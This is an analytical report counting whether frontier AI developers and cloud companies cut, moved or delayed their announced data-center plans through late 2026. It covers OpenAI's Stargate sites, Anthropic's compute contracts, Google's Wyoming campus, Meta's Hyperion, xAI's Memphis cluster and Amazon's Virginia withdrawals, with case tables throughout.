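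Later reporting raised doubts about how much there had been to pause. In July 2026 the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited the main site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Neither OpenAI nor Nscale had held a formal meeting with the local council, and the site had no grid connection, according to a Korean account of the same investigation (고, *오픈AI '스타게이트 UK' 실체 논란*). The British government had said the zone would attract £30 billion, but £20 billion of that was an estimate of what a site that size would need. The other £10 billion came from the investment firm Blackstone for a separate data center, which is still going ahead.

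One person close to the project told the Guardian that the government wanted a big announcement and asked the companies to take part. When the newspaper asked OpenAI about site visits, the company repeated its April position. If the anonymous account is right, Stargate UK provides little evidence of how often OpenAI abandons plans it has worked on.

OpenAI has confirmed that Stargate UK is paused indefinitely, and the strict count is meant to include such pauses. Both counts exclude the project only because it is too small.

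### Norway

In July 2025, OpenAI described a campus near Narvik, in northern Norway, as its first data-center project in Europe. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* lists a planned capacity of 230 MW, an ambition to add another 290 MW, and a target of 100,000 NVIDIA chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would build the campus and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI called itself only "an initial offtaker," with the option to take more capacity later.

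Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported on 15 April that OpenAI's talks with Nscale had ended without an agreement and that Microsoft would rent the space. Microsoft is taking 30,000 of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the same campus. OpenAI had wanted about half of the 230 MW, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026), so it probably lost around 115 MW.

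The Decoder lists Narvik as a site that OpenAI dropped entirely, but OpenAI told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026) that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get computing there through Microsoft. If so, OpenAI has changed partners and rents from Microsoft, which rents from Nscale. If it ends up with little or nothing at Narvik, the change is a withdrawal. OpenAI hasn't said how much capacity it will use there, so the classification is arguable, but it doesn't affect the counts because even the full 520 MW would have been about half the minimum for the broad count.

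### The 10 GW claim and its critics

Two weeks after the Norway news, OpenAI announced that it had passed its 10 GW goal for the United States. It had added more than 3 GW of the total in the previous 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes the 10 GW as signed contracts.

Some observers objected that OpenAI had changed the goal to meet it. In *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler accuses the company of "completely changing the field on which they play." The criticism has a solid basis. Stargate started as a company that would invest $500 billion in data centers for OpenAI. By the spring of 2026, Bloomberg was calling it a catchall brand for everything OpenAI did to get computing power. The French technology site Clubic (2026) reported in April that OpenAI owned no data centers, rented heavily from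 cloud companies, and was losing three infrastructure executives, including Peter Hoeschele, who had helped start the program.

The broader definition includes capacity from Amazon, which was not among Stargate's partners in January 2025. The Decoder reports that 2 GW of the 3 GW that OpenAI had just added came from Amazon. Clubic puts the value of the Amazon contract, signed in February for Amazon's Trainium chips, at $100 billion. Without Amazon's 2 GW, OpenAI would have had more than 8 GW, short of the goal.

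But the redefinition began before April. In September 2025, OpenAI was already writing about "securing" 10 GW, and its total of nearly 7 GW included capacity from CoreWeave, another cloud company. Readers therefore had reason to doubt, seven months before the milestone, that the 10 GW meant data centers built by the Stargate partners.

In September, OpenAI expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025, a stricter deadline than its original one. If the April total was only a little over 10 GW, OpenAI had roughly 7 GW at the end of January 2026, about what it reported in September. In that case, it missed the 2025 deadline by up to four months, though it still beat the original one by more than two years. The miss is a delay, so it isn't listed among the target cuts.

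An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026), places half of the 10 GW in the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI's own statements put all of it in the United States.

### Georgia

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia called Project Camellia. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gives a price in its headline that almost certainly leaves out the chips. If the 3.2 GW is facility power, the campus could run 2.3 to 2.7 GW of equipment. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt, the land, buildings and utility works alone would then cost $27 billion to $32 billion.

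The 3.2 GW is electricity that the utility Georgia Power would deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The utility could reduce the supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand on the grid is high. A cut of that size would temporarily remove almost a third of the campus's power, but it would not be a scale-back because the planned size would stay the same.

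The Georgia plan is well above the 2 GW minimum and is one of the few large OpenAI plans whose announced size is for a single site. A cut of 0.8 GW or more would be included in the strict count if OpenAI confirmed it.

### The Ohio lease

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI leased the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio for 20 years. The campus will have about 8 GW of IT power, more than the nearly 7 GW OpenAI had counted across all of Stargate eleven months earlier. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own it. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, and construction will run until 2032.

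News reports disagree about how much of the 8 GW is firm. AFP describes a campus of 4.25 GW with the possibility of another 3.75 GW. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* helps explain the split, reporting that NVIDIA is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 GW and has an option to extend its guarantee to roughly 3.8 GW more. OpenAI announced that it had secured about 8 GW, so the rules used here count all 8 GW as firm, although the second part is clearly less certain. If SB Energy built only the first part and OpenAI confirmed it, the strict count would record a cut of 47 percent.

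NVIDIA's guarantee got smaller before anyone signed it. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA was considering a backstop of $250 billion, and NVIDIA's shares fell by 5 percent. The August version has a ceiling of $105 billion. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, SB Energy could reportedly sell the site, and NVIDIA would cover the shortfall in its value up to that ceiling.

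Much of the drop from $250 billion to $105 billion may reflect the smaller area that the guarantee covers, rather than a loss of confidence in the project. The $105 billion covers 4.25 GW, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. If the $250 billion would have covered all 8 GW, which the reports don't establish, it would have been about $31 billion per gigawatt. On that assumption, support per gigawatt fell by about a fifth, while the total fell by 58 percent.

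The site stayed at 8 GW throughout. Data Center Frontier found that almost every important part of the project had moved forward between March and August. The smaller guarantee changed financing terms that were still under discussion, so it goes in neither count. It still matters for the future of the campus, because lenders have no such protection yet for the second part.

### November and December 2026

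On 4 November 2026, the day after many opponents of data centers won in the American midterm elections, senior OpenAI leaders discussed whether they would have to reset expectations for the company's 2027 capacity, according to one person familiar with the conversation. The Wall Street Journal cited that person in a report that Hindustan Times ran as *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*. Radar Digital noted two days later that OpenAI had not announced any cut, postponement or cancellation.

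OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, Friar said the company had to "keep investing to meet customer demand." OpenAI also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when negotiating over future sites.

Friar's statement doesn't contradict the report, because a company can keep all its projects and still expect less capacity next year if some of them are late. The timing of OpenAI's largest plans supports that reading, since neither the Georgia nor the Ohio site is due to deliver any capacity before 2028. A lower figure for 2027 would have to come from sites that are further along, such as those in Texas, New Mexico and Wisconsin, or from cloud contracts. The change would be a delay unless OpenAI also reduced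 the final size of one of those sites.

On 1 December, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 MW of its Jalapeno chips, which it designed with Broadcom, in a data center that it will lease from SB Energy. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, which relays the report, says that lenders were discussing an interest rate in the high teens, a sign that they see the project as risky. The data center can't be the Ohio campus, which is reserved for NVIDIA's machines. If the talks succeed, it will house about 3 percent of the 10 GW that OpenAI and Broadcom announced in 2025.

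A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion since the end of September, about 20 percent below the company's internal goal. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) covers the shortfall and a staff memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wants revenue to be the company's main business measure. OpenAI says it will pay for the Ohio lease with revenue and investors' money, so weak sales could eventually affect its plans. As of 5 December, it had not announced any capacity cuts in response.

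### How the cases sort

Seven of OpenAI's announced plans reach the 2 GW minimum for the strict count. Four are for sites or computing capacity: the Oracle agreement (4.5 GW), the Amazon contract (2 GW), Georgia (3.2 GW) and Ohio (8 GW). The other three are the chip agreements with NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, which overlap with the first four. Abilene, Stargate UAE and SoftBank's two sites are large enough only for the broad count, and the SoftBank sites qualify only if their combined 1.5 GW counts as one plan.

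OpenAI has no scale-backs under the strict count, however the arguable cases are decided. The broad count is also zero, but it rises to one if the Abilene expansion was a firm plan, and to two if NVIDIA's smaller investment also means fewer gigawatts. Several of the plans are only a few months old, and the Georgia and Ohio projects have not reached the stage at which builders usually discover problems with power and financing.

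The GW column below uses the highest firm figure, with smaller or tentative amounts described in words.

| Plan | Date | GW | Stage | What changed | Who confirmed it | Kind | Strict or broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide spending target | February 2026 | None given | Target | About $1.4 trillion became about $600 billion, then about $750 billion in July | OpenAI, to investors; press reports for July | Cut in a company-wide target, partly reversed | Listed apart |
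| NVIDIA chip agreement | March 2026 | 10 → 10 | Letter of intent | NVIDIA invested $30 billion instead of up to $100 billion | NVIDIA's chief executive | Change of financing (arguable) | Neither; broad if the gigawatts fell too |
| Abilene expansion | March 2026 | 1.2 → 1.2 | Announced as a possibility, lease unsigned | OpenAI dropped a further 0.6 GW and Microsoft took the space | OpenAI | Relocation of a possible expansion (arguable) | Neither; broad if the 0.6 GW was firm |
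| Stargate UK | April 2026 | About 0.02, possibly 0.07 later | Announced | Project on hold with no restart date | OpenAI | Indefinite pause | Neither, too small |
| Stargate Norway | April 2026 | 0.23, of which OpenAI wanted about half | Announced, no agreement signed | Microsoft rented the capacity; OpenAI plans to buy some through Microsoft | Nscale and OpenAI | Withdrawal or change of partner (arguable) | Neither, too small |
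| Ohio campus | August 2026 | 8 → 8 | Contracted | NVIDIA's guarantee, reportedly $250 billion in discussions, ended up at no more than $105 billion | NVIDIA, for the final figure | Change of financing | Neither |
| Capacity expected in 2027 | November 2026 | None given | Internal discussion | Leaders discussed lowering expectations; finance chief said expansion would continue | Press report; no decision announced | None yet | Neither |

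## The plans of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the cloud companies

Like OpenAI, the other four frontier developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) have no scale-backs under the strict or the broad count. Together the four have at least five plans of 2 GW or more, and none had announced a cut to any of these plans by 5 December 2026. One plan had grown by half, and another had more than tripled. The clearest retreats came from cloud companies. Microsoft gave up leases in early 2025, and Amazon dropped two campuses in Virginia, but neither had published how many gigawatts it gave up.

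### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic rents nearly all its computing, so most of its plans are supply contracts rather than named sites. In October 2025, it agreed to use up to one million of Google's AI chips (TPUs). AP's *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting "well over a gigawatt" online in 2026. The $50 billion plan with Fluidstack followed in November.

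Anthropic made two much larger deals in April 2026. According to Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon will provide up to 5 GW on its Trainium chips, and Google and Broadcom will provide about 3.5 GW on TPUs between 2027 and 2031. Anthropic has also signed for smaller sites. stol.it's *Anthropic schließt Milliarden-Deal mit Nvidia-Partner* describes a project of about 350 MW with the data-center company Hut 8, and a $45 billion agreement to rent computing in West Virginia. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease in Kentucky worth about $19 billion, according to *Google*, a page in Baxtel's online directory of data centers.

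The stated capacities add up to about 10 GW. This total excludes the Fluidstack, West Virginia and Kentucky deals, whose sizes have been disclosed mainly in dollars, and the computing capacity that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

The New Carlisle plan has stayed at the 2.2 GW reported in October 2025. Epoch AI now projects 1,925 MW of IT power there in 2028, or about 2.3 GW for the whole facility.

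### Whether Anthropic's commitments have shrunk

Dollars are the only measure that covers all of Anthropic's contracts. Its IPO prospectus has no gigawatt figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The total has risen with each version. A confidential draft in September 2026 put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The next version gave $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. By early November the figure was $895.4 billion through 2045, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

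These totals may not cover the same kinds of contract, so the increase could partly reflect different accounting. A comparison by supplier is safer:

| Supplier | Draft, September 2026 | Prospectus, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |

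None of the four suppliers' figures fell, and their total rose by about 18 percent in just over a month. A larger contract could still include a cut at one site, but Anthropic has announced no such cut.

A rough conversion of the $895.4 billion to gigawatts gives a plausible answer. Epoch AI estimates that owning a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year. Renting costs more, and most of Anthropic's contracts are for rented capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* and other coverage. 22V Research (2026) puts recent deals for NVIDIA's newest chips at about $16 million per megawatt per year, or $16 billion per gigawatt. At prices between those two, $895.4 billion would pay for one gigawatt for 56 to 105 years, or for 6 to 10 GW over a decade. Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that it expected to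 have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

### How easily Anthropic could leave

About 80 percent of the $518 billion in the September draft was either non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, and its Amazon contract has similar terms.

The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Inter Capital. It makes up about 13 percent of Anthropic's total commitments and is the most likely to change suddenly. SpaceX might be the one to end it, since it trains rival models and may want the machines back.

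Anthropic also leases chips that Broadcom supplies. For a $63 billion lease deal announced in October, Broadcom promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion. It also quotes an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA as saying TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than NVIDIA's chips because fewer customers can use them.

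The prospectus lists several things that could reduce Anthropic's capacity, including late power connections, permit problems, lawsuits and shortages of chips and equipment. Anthropic also warns that suppliers who compete with it could have their own reasons to limit its access. American companies have to disclose such risks before selling shares, whether or not they expect them to happen, so the list is weak evidence of a coming cut.

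Anthropic's interest in smaller sites is better evidence of strain. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic started considering 200 MW sites, smaller than it originally wanted, and later sites as small as 50 MW. Anthropic is trying to get capacity sooner, so this is a change in how it expands rather than a reduction.

### Anthropic's Australian site

The Queensland government has put on hold the Western Downs Digital Park, a planned data center with four buildings, about 1.44 GW of IT power and Anthropic as its main tenant. On 27 November 2026, it barred the regional council from deciding on the project for 60 working days, according to Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026). The government wants time to examine the effects on water, electricity and local services.

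Anthropic's Australian subsidiary has signed lease documents for only the first stage, and the lease depends on approvals. If that stage is one of four equal buildings, Anthropic has committed to about 360 MW. The hold may delay the project, but the developer has kept its application active, so the project belongs in neither count. If Queensland rejected the whole project, the broad count would include it only if Anthropic had planned for the full 1.44 GW, which the lease doesn't establish.

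### Google and the Wyoming campus

The Wyoming project looked like a scale-back for about a month. In July 2025, Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass announced a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne that could eventually grow to 10 GW, without naming a customer. By January 2026, the city had approved 2.7 GW, 50% more than the initial 1.8 GW (Jean, 2026, *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts*).

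On 9 June, Crusoe said it had paused its work "at the request of our customer" (Bass, 2026, *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site*). Two days later, Bloomberg published a different account (Torrence, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns*). Its unnamed sources said that Google had raised concerns about cost and timing under Crusoe, and that Crusoe was under pressure to leave. They said Google was still working on a deal with the remaining partners.

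Crusoe disputed parts of this. Its spokesperson said the company had been in exclusive talks with a potential customer but had no signed agreement. A person familiar with its business said Crusoe's budget was within the customer's range and the company was still discussing a role in the project.

According to *Partner Pulling Out Doesn't Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* (Jean, 2026), Tallgrass said that Crusoe had left about two months earlier and that work had never stopped. The local utility, Black Hills, also said that the project was not on pause and that the customer had already contributed more than $200 million toward generation equipment. The money was refundable, so the customer could still withdraw, but few companies would tie up that much in a project they were about to drop.

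The accounts differ over when Crusoe left and whether it had a choice, but none reports that the customer left. According to Baxtel, Laramie County confirmed in July that Google owned the project through a subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings. Google renamed the campus Project Tembo. Oladimeji (2026) gives its size as 2.7 GW, with construction finishing by 2031.

The $17 billion Wyoming data center that Google announced on 5 November is the same project. CNA's *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* names Tallgrass and Black Hills among Google's partners, and Baxtel traces the site from Crusoe's plan to Google's announcement. It is unclear how much of the campus the money covers. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt, so $17 billion would pay for about 1.4 GW of IT power, excluding chips. A 2.7 GW facility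 would have roughly 2.25 GW of IT power and cost about $27 billion on the same basis, so the $17 billion may cover only the first phases.

The Wyoming project belongs in neither count because replacing Crusoe was a change of partner. It would enter the strict count if Google confirmed a final size of about 2 GW or less, though Google could argue that the 2.7 GW figure came from its partners.

### Google's other sites

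Google didn't end its relationship with Crusoe altogether. In June, Crusoe still listed a campus near Amarillo, Texas, among its contracts, and local news outlets have reported that Google will use it. Epoch AI projects that the site, called Goodnight, will have computing power equal to about two million NVIDIA H100 chips by October 2027.

Most of Google's recent announcements give dollar amounts rather than gigawatts. Google plans to spend $15 billion on data centers in Malaysia in 2027 and 2028. In November 2026, Lea County, New Mexico, approved $130 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a Google campus, according to Baxtel. New Mexico counties use these bonds to give large projects a property-tax exemption, and the approved amount is a ceiling, so it is a poor guide to the campus's power capacity.

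Google therefore has far more data centers under way than its single entry in the case table suggests. If it shrank one, there would be no published gigawatt figure to measure the cut against. Google's clean record is weaker evidence than Meta's, because Meta has given sizes for its largest sites.

### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta announced in July 2025 that Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio, would be 1 GW and start up in 2026, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*. The size hasn't changed, but the full gigawatt will be late. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects 740 MW of IT power in January 2027 and 868 MW in July 2027. Facility power would pass 1 GW on one of those dates, depending on the multiplier used to convert from IT power. IT power alone would reach 1 GW only in the third quarter of 2028, when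 a gas plant for the last group of buildings should be ready. Meta didn't specify whether it meant IT or facility power.

Epoch AI's estimates for Prometheus have changed much more than Meta's plan for the site. An Epoch AI table compiled around the middle of 2026 projected computing power equal to 840,000 H100s there by late August. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from only four of the six large tents that house computers at the southern end of the site. About 69 percent of the neighboring power plant's capacity was running, which fits four tents out of six. Epoch AI's figure for that date is now 536,000, a 36 percent reduction that reflects better evidence rather than a cut to the site by Meta.

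Meta has expanded its plans for Hyperion, its data center in Louisiana. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* describes the original project as a $10 billion, 1.5 GW complex. In July 2025, Meta said it would bring 2 GW online by 2030 and expand to 5 GW in later years. Meta now describes 5 GW as the cluster's capacity "once complete," so 5 GW is its firm planned size.

The first 2 GW of Meta's Hyperion data center looks secure. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW of IT power in early 2028, or nearly 2 GW for the whole facility, about two years ahead of Meta's target. The local utility is building three gas plants totaling about 2.3 GW, and several data-center buildings already have roofs. No computers were running there by autumn 2026.

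Evidence for the other 3 GW is much weaker. Epoch AI has found nothing concrete showing that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 GW. If Meta stopped at 2 GW and said so, that would be a 60 percent cut under the strict count, even though the campus would be larger than the one Meta first announced.

Meta also announced a campus in El Paso, Texas, in October 2025, and plans to open it in 2028. It said the site could grow to 1 GW but didn't commit to that size, so El Paso doesn't yet belong in either count.

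### xAI's data centers in Memphis

xAI built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024, inside an old appliance factory in Memphis, according to measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The site started with 100,000 NVIDIA chips and now has 340 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 is much larger. Epoch AI lists it at 1,246 MW, the most of any data center it tracks, and its August estimate had the site reaching 1,531 MW in early 2027.

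Baxtel's *xAI* gives xAI's goal as 2 GW across the cluster, which includes a building in Mississippi, and lists another Memphis building for 2028. Even without the 2028 building, Colossus 1 and the projected Colossus 2 would together have about 1.9 GW of IT power and more than 2 GW of facility power.

The main change is who uses the machines. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and now shares Colossus 2 with SpaceX and Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX bought. Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. By October, the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Hindustan Times says Anthropic expected in December. At 22V Research's price of $16 million per megawatt per year, the larger sum would rent about 2.3 GW. The two Memphis sites have only about 1.6 GW of IT power, so Anthropic is probably paying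 a premium, using capacity elsewhere, or both.

xAI has given up a large share of its computing to a competitor, but no site has shrunk. Under the rule that capacity belongs to the company that uses it, Colossus 1 moved from xAI's list to Anthropic's in May. Treating the lease as an xAI withdrawal would turn a project that xAI completed, and then rented out, into a failure. It does mean that the size of xAI's sites is a poor guide to how much computing xAI has for its own models.

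### How the developers' plans sort

The five plans of at least 2 GW are Anthropic's deal with Amazon, its deal with Google and Broadcom, Google's Wyoming campus, Meta's Hyperion and xAI's Memphis cluster. New Carlisle would be a sixth, but it is not counted separately because it may supply part of Anthropic's 5 GW from Amazon. Prometheus and Anthropic's first Google deal are under 2 GW, so they appear only in the broad count.

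| Plan | Date | GW | Stage | What changed | Who confirmed it | Kind | Strict or broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first Google deal | October 2025 | Over 1 → over 1 | Contracted | No change announced | None needed | Held | Neither |
| Anthropic: Amazon | April 2026 | 5 → 5 | Contracted | No change announced | None needed | Held | Neither |
| Anthropic: Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 3.5 → 3.5 | Contracted | No change announced | None needed | Held | Neither |
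| Anthropic: SpaceX | May to October 2026 | No total given | Partly online | Commitment rose from $45 billion to as much as $120.5 billion | Anthropic | Growth | Neither |
| Anthropic: Queensland | November 2026 | 1.44, of which Anthropic has leased the first stage | Lease signed, approvals pending | State put the council's decision on hold | Queensland government | Possible delay | Neither |
| Google: Wyoming | June 2026 | 1.8 → 2.7 | Site preparation | Google took over from Crusoe | Laramie County; Google, for the project | Change of partner; growth | Neither |
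| Meta: Prometheus | 2026 | 1 → 1 | Partly online | Full gigawatt slips to 2027 or 2028 | Epoch AI's estimate | Delay | Neither |
| Meta: Hyperion | July 2025 | 1.5 → 5 | Under construction | Meta enlarged the plan | Meta | Growth | Neither |
| xAI: Memphis cluster | May 2026 | 2 → 2 | Mostly online | Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Anthropic and SpaceX | Change of user | Neither |

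The two April deals are eight months old, and deliveries under the Broadcom deal don't start until 2027, so neither has had much time to go wrong. In nearly two years, Hyperion has gone through site clearing, power approvals and most of the early construction without losing capacity.

### Microsoft's retreat and return

Microsoft's cutback in early 2025 was the largest by any cloud company in this period. TD Cowen analysts estimated that it had abandoned about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months.

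The total is large enough for the strict count, but it combines many leases and early agreements that Microsoft hadn't announced as a single plan. Few of the sites had a public size or a named AI developer as user. The episode therefore doesn't qualify for either count, though it is good evidence that a big buyer can change its plans quickly while its deals are still at an early stage.

Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater, its campus in Wisconsin, in January 2025, but it delayed the project and did not cancel it. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the whole campus would be running by September 2027. Epoch AI's latest estimate is the second quarter of 2028, at 2,263 MW of IT power, which would make Fairwater Wisconsin the largest data center it tracks.

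In April 2026, The Information ran the headline "Microsoft Slowed AI Spending. Now It's Playing Catchup." Microsoft had by then taken the land in Abilene that OpenAI no longer wanted, and it took over the Norwegian capacity the same month. A year earlier, Google and Meta had picked up some of the leases that Microsoft gave up. While demand is this strong, capacity that one company drops tends to go to another, so the total being built can keep rising even as individual companies scale back.

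Microsoft became more selective again in November 2026, when it declined to expand a Texas agreement with Nscale. Bloomberg reported that it also planned to tighten its oversight of projects with Nscale and two similar companies, according to CNA. The counts exclude this refusal, as they do Abilene, because declining an expansion doesn't reduce an existing plan.

IBTimes UK reported that Microsoft also pulled out of Nscale's supercomputer project at Loughton, in Essex. The site was to start at 50 MW and could have grown to 90 MW, which is less than a tenth of the minimum for the broad count.

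### Amazon in Virginia

Amazon has withdrawn two Virginia plans that had met strong local opposition. In October 2026, it gave up plans for four data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Loudoun County, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Amazon had paid $427 million for the land earlier that year, about four times its assessed value. Under the settlement, it will never build data centers there and will give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Most of the remaining land will go to housing and other buildings.

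The reports give no power figure for the Loudoun plan, but its floor area sets a rough limit on its power use. The four buildings would have covered a little over 800,000 square feet. The plans for Google's 2.7 GW Wyoming campus called for five buildings of up to 800,000 square feet each. At that density, the Loudoun site would have used about 540 MW. Ordinary cloud data centers use less power per square foot, so the plan was almost certainly too small to be included in the broad count.

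Amazon's earlier withdrawal was much bigger. In July 2025, it dropped a 7.2-million-square-foot campus in Louisa County, Virginia, that would have been one of the largest in the world, according to TechTarget's *AWS tables Virginia data center after community pushback*. Amazon's attorney confirmed the withdrawal. The campus would have used about 1.2 GW at a quarter of the Wyoming density and nearly 5 GW at the full density. It may be the largest single project that any of these companies has abandoned, but the counts exclude it because Amazon gave no gigawatt figure and named no AI developer as its user. Amazon went ahead with two other campuses in the county that already had permission.

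| Plan | Date | GW | Stage | What changed | Who confirmed it | Kind | Strict or broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: leases in the US and Europe | Early 2025 | About 2 in total, across many sites | Leases and early agreements | Microsoft gave them up; Google and Meta took some | TD Cowen's analysts; Microsoft only in general terms | Withdrawals | Neither, no single announced plan |
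| Microsoft: Fairwater Wisconsin | January 2025 | Now about 2.3 of IT power | Under construction | Second phase paused; completion now likely in 2028 | Epoch AI's estimate, for the date | Delay | Neither |
| Microsoft: Loughton | 2026 | 0.05, possibly 0.09 later → 0 | Announced | Microsoft reportedly left the project | Press report | Withdrawal | Neither, too small |
| Amazon: Louisa County | July 2025 | None given, possibly over 1 | Seeking local approval | Amazon dropped the campus | Amazon's attorney | Withdrawal | Neither, no stated size |
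| Amazon: Loudoun County | October 2026 | None given, probably under 0.6 | Land bought, site plan filed | Amazon agreed never to build data centers there | Amazon | Withdrawal | Neither, too small |

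## Why plans are cut, moved or delayed

Most changes in the case tables delayed a plan or moved it to another company, and few removed capacity altogether. The outcome depends mainly on what went wrong and how much the builder had already spent. A zoning fight can end a project that is still bare land, but a missing permit usually only delays a campus whose buildings are finished.

### Power and equipment shortages

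A data center can't open without electricity and electrical equipment, and the wait for both is long. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and manufacturers quote three to five years for one component of large transformers. Buyers pay deposits to hold a place in line, commonly 10 to 15 percent of the price for on-site power equipment.

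These shortages usually cause delays, because a builder that has bought land and paid deposits has good reason to wait. They can also lead a builder to move a project if another site can get power sooner.

The cloud company Nebius had a typical delay at its main New Jersey campus, where the planned size never changed. In March 2025, the builder, DataOne, planned to have 100 MW ready by the end of the year. Late deliveries stretched the first phase from four months to six, and installing the electrical and cooling systems then took longer than putting up the building. In September, a DataOne executive said the full first building was about to be delivered. But satellite images from mid-December showed that half of it still lacked cooling units, and only about 25 MW was running.

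Cooling units are a useful sign of readiness because a building without them can't run many computers, even if its owner calls it complete. Permit applications can give an earlier warning of delays. One application for OpenAI's New Mexico campus listed two models of gas turbine, "depending on availability for purchase," which suggests that the builder had not secured either.

### Permits and pipelines: the New Mexico campus

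A data-center campus that generates its own power needs an air-quality permit for the power plant and often a new pipeline for the fuel. Different agencies decide on the permit and the pipeline, and the builder can put up the computer halls while waiting for those decisions. The wait typically delays the project, sometimes leaving finished buildings empty.

Project Jupiter, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the clearest example. It is one of five sites the Stargate partners named in September 2025. The original design had two gas-turbine plants, East and West, and in November 2025 the developers applied for a separate permit for each.

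A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and faces a tougher review. By applying separately for the two plants, the developers could propose caps just under that limit, at 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 tons for West. A single application would have covered about 499 tons. In December, the state's Environment Department replied that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that the proposed caps were too close to the limit to enforce. In March 2026, it moved its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plan to amend the applications.

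On 27 April, the developers withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle (2026) said the new plant would have up to 2.45 GW of capacity and emit 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than the turbines. That reduction is consistent with the roughly 37 tons a year in the new application.

The plant still needs gas after the switch to fuel cells. Transwestern, a pipeline company owned by Energy Transfer, planned a pipeline of about 17 miles to bring 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day from El Paso. That is about 4.9 GW of energy, enough for about 2.4 GW of electricity if the fuel cells convert half of it. The plant would need nearly all of that gas to run at full power.

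Transwestern applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in January 2026 for fast-track approval of a proposed New Mexico pipeline for a data center, hoping to finish by August. On 20 March, the New Mexico State Land Office denied a right-of-way across state trust land. On 13 April, FERC staff objected that the application lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. That office received the review request only the next day and had 30 days to respond, according to Source NM's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026). The developers had the same 30 days to fix the application.

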